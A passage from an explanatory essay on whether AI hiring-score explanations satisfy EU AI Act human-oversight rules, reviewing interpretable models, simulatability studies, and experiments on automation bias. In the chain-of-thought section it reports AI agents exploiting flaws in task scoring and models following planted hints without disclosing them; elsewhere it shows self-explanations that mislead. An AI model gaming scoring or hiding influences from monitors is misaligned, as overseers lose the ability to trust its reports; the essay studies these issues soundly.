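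The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compares additive models with and without terms for pairs of columns. Adding the pairs raised a standard measure of accuracy only from 0.829 to 0.831 for predicting diabetes, but it halved the typical error for predicting bicycle hire, from 99.8 to 49.4. Demand for bicycles depends on combinations, such as the hour and whether it is a working day, which a sum of separate contributions can't capture. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise predicts that additive models will lose accuracy where complex combinations dominate and remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking of the methods for sorting cases into two classes.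 A provider that wants a readable model for marking applicants "suitable" or "not suitable" would therefore have to try several.

Koike adds that additive models can be unreadable in practice. Even with the whole model on paper, its curves and contour maps may be so irregular that an expert can't check them against what is known about the subject.

### Applications written in free text

These results come from tables, but a CV is text. One way to handle text is with a concept bottleneck model, which first rates the input on a set of named concepts and then makes its prediction from the ratings alone. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes versions for text in which a language model supplies the ratings. Such a model might give our applicant 2 out of 5 for project experience and 4 out of 5 for statistics, then use a simple formula to turn these ratings into a score.

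The recruiter could then check the formula but not the ratings. If the language model gives people who took parental leave lower ratings for project experience, the forbidden ground still affects the result, only at an earlier step. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that finely graded ratings can also carry details of the input beyond the named concepts, which makes the predictions accurate but the explanations unfaithful. Simple yes-or-no ratings largely prevent this but are much less accurate. Many of these methods also depend on a list of concepts, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes, so an unusual strength that nobody listed may not count in an applicant's favour.

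The company Guide Labs has gone further and built a whole language model with named concepts inside. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has a layer based on more than 33,000 concepts just before the output. The contributions to each piece of text add up exactly. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and the penalty from the concept layer did not grow with scale. Barez and colleagues are less optimistic about interpretable language models, because designs that remove most of a network's connections would have to be impractically large to match ordinary models.

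Steerling-8B weakens the claim that interpretable models can't read text, but its explanations of its outputs are incomplete. Some information reaches the output without passing through named concepts, and an ordinary neural network still decides which concepts apply to a CV. A recruiter might learn that "limited experience" lowered a candidate's score without learning that the model applied that concept because of the candidate's parental leave.

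### Doing without an opaque model

If nobody can give a true account of how the score was produced, supporters of the process view can conclude that the employer shouldn't use this kind of system to score people. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should be allowed to deploy an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether opaque models are ever necessary for such decisions.

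The employer could replace the CV with a form that asks about degrees, tools and projects, and rate the answers with a scorecard. A language model could still help recruiters find passages in supporting documents, as long as it didn't influence the score. Applicants would have more to fill in, and the form would miss things a CV might have shown.

Rudin's rule doesn't settle what to do if the card is slightly worse. Suppose that, among 1,000 applicants of whom 50 are suitable, the opaque system finds 45 and the card finds 42. Choosing the card means three fewer suitable people get an interview, but the employer can see the reason for every rejection. Whether seeing those reasons justifies the three lost interviews depends largely on how many unlawful deductions auditors would otherwise miss.

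A further objection is that human recruiters can't give a true account of their decisions either. Psychologists have long known that people offer plausible but wrong reasons for what they do, so an employer that gives up the software may only exchange one opaque process for another. Barez and colleagues offer three replies. First, in critical fields, other people can check a person's reasons against documents and other evidence. Second, training can teach a model, even by accident, to separate its reasoning from its words, which people don't normally learn to do. Third, researchers can examine a model's internal activity without the ethical objection to inspecting a recruiter's brain. The third reply supports a higher standard for machines only if the inspection works, and Barez and colleagues concede that current methods are resource-intensive and scale poorly.

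## The view that an explanation is good enough if it helps predict the system

On the prediction view, an explanation of the score of 62 is good enough if it helps the recruiter predict how the system would score similar applicants. It doesn't have to mirror the computation that produced the score, even in the simplified form of a causal abstraction. A recruiter who has shared an office with a colleague for years can often tell which applicants that colleague will turn down, without any theory of how the colleague's brain works. An explanation should give the recruiter the same kind of familiarity with the recruitment system.

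An explanation that gives false reasons can still fail this standard. A reader of the paragraph about limited project experience would expect two more projects to raise the score and removing the career break to change nothing. Both predictions are wrong, so supporters of the prediction view would reject the paragraph, and they could do so without looking inside the model.

Supporters of the prediction view and the process view disagree about explanations that name the wrong cause but give the right forecasts. Suppose a hiring system deducts points for any long period without an employer, but the explanation attributes the deduction to parental leave. If every applicant with a long gap had taken parental leave, a recruiter who believed the explanation would never make a wrong prediction. The explanation is false on the process view, but on the prediction view it is good enough until someone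 applies who spent a year travelling.

Article 14(4)(a) gives the prediction view some support. Overseers must be able to notice unexpected performance, and they can do that only if they have expectations about how the system will perform.

### Simulatability

The term for this property is simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would infer that the model will also answer "yes" for starfish. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

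*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed two measures for explanations of this kind. Precision measures whether the reader's inferences match what the model does, and generality measures whether the explanation reveals anything about other inputs. An explanation such as "this applicant scored 62 because of this CV" would never mislead anyone, but only because it implies nothing about other CVs.

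Precision can also make an explanation look more useful than it is, because the reader might have guessed correctly without it. Mayne and Kang's team therefore measured how much better a predictor does with an explanation than without one.

### The experiment

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets are tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employees who might resign. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about driverless cars.

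Each model read a description of a case, such as a patient's age and test results, then chose one of two answers and explained its choice. The researchers then picked a similar case, which for tabular data was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids the impossible cases that artificial edits can create, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40.

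A separate language model acted as the predictor. It saw the original case, the answer and the new case, and guessed how the model under test would answer the new case. It made one guess without the explanation and one with it. Five predictor models did this for each model under test, and the researchers averaged their accuracy. They call their measure normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

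The gain is the share of the predictors' errors that explanations remove, on balance. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, they remove 4 of every 20 errors, a gain of 20%. A rise from 60% to 64% removes 4 of every 40 errors, a gain of only 10%. The gain is zero if explanations make no difference and negative if they make predictions worse.

### How much the explanations helped

All 18 models produced explanations that helped on average, with gains from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. Some of the results were:

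| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Even with GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors were wrong in nearly one case in five. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Gemma 3 27B, however, Mayne and colleagues estimate that always predicting the model's most likely answer would give a gain of 91%, compared with the actual 34.9%.

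Explanations helped partly by reducing a basic error. Without them, the predictors expected the model's answer to change too often. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a different answer in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. Perhaps any sensible explanation would have reduced this error, even one unrelated to the model's actual criteria.

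To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations led to better predictions in all five families, even when the replacements came from stronger models. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her employer. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there less than two years, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and junior post. When the new case gave her a postgraduate degree and three to five years with the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both answers from the models' own explanations, but all five were wrong when the explanations were swapped.

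Self-explanations had an NSG 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than other models' explanations. In the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. Across the families, an outside model that saw only the case and the answer could supply 88% to 95% of the benefit of self-explanations.

Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested for such knowledge differently and found no evidence of it. They trained two small models to predict the effects of changes to a prompt, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This disagreement matters a good deal on the process view, because an outsider's plausible guess isn't a report of what happened. Supporters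 of the prediction view can accept either result, because a good forecast is useful whether it comes from the model itself or from an outsider.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

For the larger models in the study, all five predictors gave the wrong answer with about 6% to 9% of explanations. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which may be too harsh for some of them, because the count appears to include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

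In one moral dilemma, a driverless car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that swerving would require an active manoeuvre that put people outside the car at risk, and that keeping to the current path is generally preferable. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same reversal after appealing to a principle of not taking active measures to harm others, so both models chose the option that killed the men in both versions.

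A case from the income data is closer to recruitment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and named her occupation as the main factor. Its explanation did not mention race or marital status. Sonnet then predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education earned less. Race and marital status both changed, so this pair can't show which of them mattered, but a reader of the explanation would not have expected either to affect the prediction.

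Such cases don't prove that models systematically hide social bias. In the income data, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes to race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

Explanations helped less with the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B the gain was −30.4%, meaning its explanations made predictions worse. Two models were also tested on questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent, and the gains were 9.4% and 2.9%. Explanations seem to help least when the question is which people to favour, and a recruiter faces a version of that question with every applicant.

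### Chains of thought that are informative but unfaithful

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even when it is unfaithful. This matters most for monitoring, in which a person or a program reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Barez and colleagues deny that a chain of thought is enough to explain an output, but they present the case for monitoring as one of the alternatives to their own position. In that case, a monitor can benefit from an incomplete chain as long as it contains some sign of malicious intent. They cite experiments in which chains of thought revealed that AI agents were exploiting flaws in the scoring of their tasks.

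Chains of thought may also be most revealing when the reasoning is hard, because a model can act on a simple influence without mentioning it but may need to write out the steps of a complicated one. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) found this pattern across eleven models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. All the models followed simple hints planted in a question, but most of them rarely followed complex hints without revealing that they had.

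In the recruiter example, deducting points for parental leave doesn't take complicated reasoning, and such a simple influence can be missing from the chain of thought. Karvonen and colleagues asked a small model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its chain of thought mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. Someone who relied on the chain of thought would have predicted the same choice in any order. METR's argument is therefore stronger for elaborate misconduct than for the small, unstated preferences that could distort a shortlist.

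### Whether people would predict better too

All of Mayne and colleagues' predictors were language models, and the gain they got from explanations may not carry over to a recruiter. The gain also varied between models. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate without explanations and improved less with them, from 79.4% to 84.2%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that model predictors can also bypass explanations altogether.

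Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without its explanations. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%, which is small enough to be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

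The volunteers' notes show that they did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

The study was small and used an older model, and the volunteers predicted its answers to general knowledge questions. A recruiter who sees hundreds of scores from the same system might learn how it tends to score candidates and make better use of the explanations, but a provider would have to test this with recruiters. On this evidence, language models are a poor substitute for recruiters in such a test, since Hong and Roth's language-model predictor agreed with the volunteers' yes-or-no guesses only about 60% of the time.

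### From yes-or-no tables to CVs

The main experiment also used short descriptions with a fixed set of features and only two possible answers, whereas our recruitment system reads free text and gives a score out of 100. The difference in outputs is easier to deal with than the difference in inputs. If the employer interviews everyone who scores 65 or more, the recruiter mainly needs to predict whether an applicant would reach 65, which is also a yes-or-no question.

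Free text is a harder case. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviour by language models, mostly on prompts from real users, and tested which changes to the prompt made it disappear. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers a piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 runs. The code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly, and when the researchers replaced them with "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30 runs. The researchers also asked two other models, one small and one large, to explain their own unexpected behaviour. Their explanations did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8.

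Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because of the tasks. They chose odd behaviour and mistakes, which are probably harder to explain than ordinary answers. Their result is therefore a poor guide to explanations for the average CV, but Article 14 expects an overseer to catch odd behaviour and mistakes.

How much an explanation helps prediction also depends on its form. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested three models on questions about short passages of text. Reasons written after the answer raised the predictor's accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points, while chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose final explanations were more useful than their much longer chains of thought. A provider therefore can't assume that either form will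 work best for CVs.

An explanation can also be less helpful for predicting cases that differ more from the one it explains. When Mayne and colleagues allowed the new case to differ in up to five features, the gain for Qwen3-32B fell. Two applicants for the same job usually differ in far more than five ways. An explanation of one applicant's score may therefore help the recruiter predict the effect of a small change to that CV, but help little in predicting the next applicant's score.

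### Which explanation to doubt

The recruiter can't tell from an average gain which paragraphs are misleading. Suppose the recruiter reads 400 paragraphs and uses each to predict the effect of one change. At GPT-5.2's rate of 7.7%, about 31 of them would lead to a wrong prediction, and those might look just like the others. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

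A model's stated confidence somewhat indicates how useful its explanation is for prediction. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for medium confidence and 2.9 for low. The recruitment system could display this confidence and warn recruiters about the weaker explanations. But the models rarely reported low confidence, and explanations given with high confidence could still mislead.

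The provider could also measure the gain for the changes that matter most. For example, it could take pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break and check whether the paragraphs help people predict the difference in scores. Mayne and colleagues recommend this kind of targeted audit for particular uses. But a provider who has scored both versions already knows what the career break does. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model on a changed input can observe the result and has no need to predict it.

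Explanations may still be useful for suggesting which changes to try, since a CV allows too many for a recruiter to test them all. Our recruiter could add two projects, find that the score stays at 62 and conclude that the model's explanation was wrong, but this would not reveal the effect of parental leave. A program could test more changes. Karvonen and colleagues' system ran 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour, at a total of $1 to $2 for each behaviour, so a similar search for 400 applicants might cost $400 to $800. If the search found that the career break affected the score, that discovery would come from the experiments rather than the model's explanation.

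## The view that overseers cannot be relied on, and the experiments on people

Suppose such a search finds that the career break lowered our applicant's score by 16 points, and the system shows this to the recruiter next to the score. The recruiter may still reject the applicant, perhaps because the finding is one line on a crowded screen, or because the employer seems to want people with unbroken careers. Sceptics argue that nobody should assume overseers will interpret outputs correctly just because a provider has given them the means to. Only experiments on people can show whether they will, and sceptics find the results so far discouraging.

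### Why sceptics doubt human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. The least demanding only restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding, which include the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, call for people to understand the algorithm, override it where necessary and weigh other information for themselves. Green concludes that, according to the vast majority of research, people can't reliably do what any of these documents call for.

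Much of this research concerns automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when a recruiter never opens the CV of a strong applicant whom the system didn't flag. They make commission errors when they follow the system's advice despite evidence against it, as when a recruiter rejects a low-scoring applicant whose CV is plainly good. Experts are susceptible too, and Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system. This is a problem for Article 14(4)(b), which requires only that overseers remain aware of the bias.

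People also depart from good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States have often overridden algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition, by contrast, judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Urging overseers to trust algorithms less might have helped the police but could have made the judges' decisions worse, so overseers have to be able to tell which outputs are wrong.

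Green thinks this difficulty is built into oversight. An organisation usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. The argument is weaker for some errors. A recruiter may be worse than the system at predicting who will do well at work and still know that parental leave is no reason to deduct 16 points. Green also mentions that staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their screening tool's errors.

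### How oversight can legitimise a system and shift the blame

If oversight doesn't work, a law that requires it can do harm by making a poor system look safe. Green's main example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written list of concerns about the tool and relied on judges' discretion. Green argues that, given these doubts, the court should have kept the scores from judges until the tool improved.

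Oversight can also shift the blame to whoever was closest to the decision. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, even though the department's leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

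Something similar could happen to our recruiter. If the rejected applicant complains, the employer can say that a person made the decision, and the provider can say that the recruiter was free to override the score. But the recruiter saw only a paragraph about limited project experience, and nothing showed that the score had been lowered for parental leave. Article 14 doesn't make the recruiter legally responsible, but an employer could still treat the case as the recruiter's mistake.

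Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare such reassurances to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. They object in particular to the phrase "human in the loop". In a robotic control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A recruiter who clicks "reject" usually sends nothing back to the scoring system, so the phrase suggests a kind of control that the recruiter doesn't have. They advise readers who see the phrase to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. Their paper presents no new data, and its doubts about oversight rest largely on Green and on Vaccaro and colleagues' review of experiments.

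### What sceptics would require instead

Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify in writing why it suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The agency would have to assume that oversight doesn't work until someone proves otherwise. The experiments would start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and continue with the professionals who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and decide whether to approve the algorithm. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm, such as by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

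A private employer has no city council to approve its software, so only the demand for evidence is easy to apply to recruitment. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for it to mandate tests of human oversight. Such a requirement would make the sceptical view less bleak than it first appears, because a provider could answer the objection by showing that recruiters do catch the system's errors.

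### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people more than just being told the AI's confidence. They asked online workers to judge whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each of the three tasks. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right, close to what people achieved alone. Participants earned more for correct answers, and the review tasks included a bonus that they couldn't get by just copying the AI.

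Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. But on beer reviews and law questions, explanations of the AI's answer tended to improve people's decisions when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong.

The law questions come closest to our recruitment system because their explanations were short passages of prose. The researchers condensed explanations from a preparation book for correct answers and wrote supporting arguments in the same style for wrong ones. None of these passages described how the AI had reached its answer, so they could be plausible but not faithful. A recruiter who reads a fluent paragraph about limited project experience is in much the same position. Hong and Roth's small study of GPT-4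 also gives reason for caution, since explanations raised volunteers' confidence far more than their accuracy.

### True explanations that people did not act on

Supporters of the process view could reply that these people needed true explanations. A 2023 study of American hospital staff, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, tested explanations that did reveal the fault. Its 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). They read real cases of respiratory failure along with an AI model's ratings of the likely causes, such as pneumonia or heart failure. Half also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on.

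In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The researchers also trained models to be biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

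But a heat map conveys this fault poorly. A bright patch over the bones shows which part of the image the model used, and the doctor has to work out that the model is responding to age. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence such as "this patient's age raised the estimate" might have worked better.

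The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment in which the prohibited ground of discrimination was much easier to see. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

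About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, so users of the generic AI could see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers also warned them that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

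The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

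Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Everyone who had an AI saw its grades, so the experiment can't show whether the grades made people more or less critical than a bare recommendation would have.

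These results are still a problem for the process view. Its supporters expect a recruiter who reads "two years of parental leave, deduct 16 points" to reverse the deduction. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Employers may therefore need to pair a true explanation with a clear instruction, such as "never let a career break count against an applicant".

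### Why better average results can hide over-reliance

An explanation that merely makes people follow advice more often will raise their accuracy if the advice is usually right. An experiment can show whether explanations help people catch errors only if it includes wrong advice and reports those results separately. The study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation brought it to 88.5%, a further increase small enough to be due to chance.

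The largest reviews mostly concern average performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They expressed each result as a difference between two averages, divided by how widely the scores varied:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

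People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, and the beer reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiment fall between them:

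| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when to ignore the AI, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not, and would have done better to accept every answer. If this pattern holds for recruitment, overseers will become less useful as systems improve, at least for catching ordinary mistakes.

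Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. The review covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

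This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. Even if explanations caused the gains, they may have done so only by leading people to accept more good advice. The finding is therefore compatible with Bansal and colleagues' result that explanations can make people worse at catching errors.

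Sceptics should also be careful with these reviews. Wilson and colleagues correctly cite the earlier one to show that adding a human doesn't guarantee better performance. But Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruiter who prevented unlawful rejections would serve that aim, but would count as a failure in a review of accuracy if they made slightly worse predictions about job performance.

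### Explanations that reduced over-reliance

Some explanations help people notice that an AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports an experiment in which members of the public interpreted radiology reports. On tasks that both the AI and people working alone got wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved people towards the right answer. An explanation can help in this way when its argument is weak and the reader can recognise the weakness.

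Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect on book reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could get these reviews right on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. A recruiter can't learn this way from a hidden deduction, because nothing on the screen shows that the score is wrong.

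The researchers also tried explanations that gave people reasons to doubt the AI. When its confidence was low, the system highlighted evidence for the second most likely answer as well as the first. On all three tasks, people then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. Their overall accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because people who doubt the AI's answer may still not know the right one.

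Another remedy is to have people reach a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's advice, which Green notes can help them make better use of it. In our example, the recruiter would read the CV and record a provisional judgement before seeing the score of 62. For borderline scores, the system could also give reasons for and against an interview. Both measures would take time, and the employer bought the software to save time on several hundred applications.

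### Testing overseers with planted errors

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways to check whether oversight meets Article 14. An auditor can go through a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. This takes little effort, but a recruiter could satisfy every item and still miss every unlawful deduction. An auditor can instead give overseers a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and see which errors they catch. That requires expertise in experiments on people, and the result may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an experiment where the checklist is inconclusive.

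AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, recommends such a test in its non-binding guidance on human oversight. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one of the agency's examples, a system for managing insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The employer or hospital would run the test before putting the system into use and again as training, but only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could harm someone.

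AESIA presents this as a measure against automation bias, under Article 14(4)(b), and it plants wrong outputs. A provider could adapt it to Article 14(4)(c) by planting false explanations. Suppose ten recruiters read 20 applications each, or 200 in all. In 160 cases, the paragraph names a factor that did affect the score, according to the provider's own tests. In the other 40, the provider has substituted a false paragraph, for example one that blames limited project experience when the career break lowered the score. The recruiters accept or reject each explanation:

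| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False explanation | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Sound explanation | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The recruiters catch 26 of the 40 false explanations, or 65%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives about 15 points:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{40}} \approx 0.15$$

The true rate could therefore be from about 50% to 80%. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points, the provider would need about 350 planted explanations, or 1,750 cases in total if the proportions stayed the same.

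The recruiters also wrongly reject 24 of the 160 sound explanations, or 15%. This figure matters because a recruiter could catch all 40 false ones by rejecting everything. If these recruiters had chosen their 50 rejections at random, they would have caught only about 10 false explanations. They can evidently tell false explanations from sound ones to some extent, at least in this test.

A rejection, like the "suitable" label, is less reliable when the thing it is meant to detect is rare. In the test, 26 of the 50 rejections are right. If only 10 of 200 explanations were false in real use, recruiters with the same abilities would catch six or seven of them and wrongly reject about 28 sound ones, so about one rejection in five would be right.

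The average may also hide large differences between recruiters. Each of the ten recruiters read four false explanations. Six might have caught all four, one might have caught two, and three might have caught none, for the same total of 26. The employer would then have six excellent overseers and three who offered no protection against false explanations. The margin of 15 points would also be too small, because it was calculated as if the 40 cases were independent.

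A good result may only mean that the planted explanations were easy to spot. If an explanation mentions limited project experience and the CV lists eight projects, the recruiter can catch the error by reading the CV. To catch a false explanation that fits the CV, recruiters would need further help, such as a button that rescores the CV without the career break. The provider should therefore plant the kind of false explanation that its system actually produces, and give recruiters the tools they will have at work.

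The test also does not measure what the recruiters would do next. Someone who rejects the paragraph might still trust the 62 and turn the applicant down, so the provider should record the interview decisions as well. It should also give some recruiters the same applications without the paragraphs. If those recruiters made equally good decisions, the explanations would not be helping.

These recruiters were probably more alert because they knew they were being tested than they would be at the end of a long day of real applications, so 65% may be closer to their best performance than to their usual one. Article 14 sets no minimum score. An employer that accepted this result would be accepting that its recruiters miss about one false explanation in three, even under test conditions.

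## What the Act, the courts and the draft standard settle

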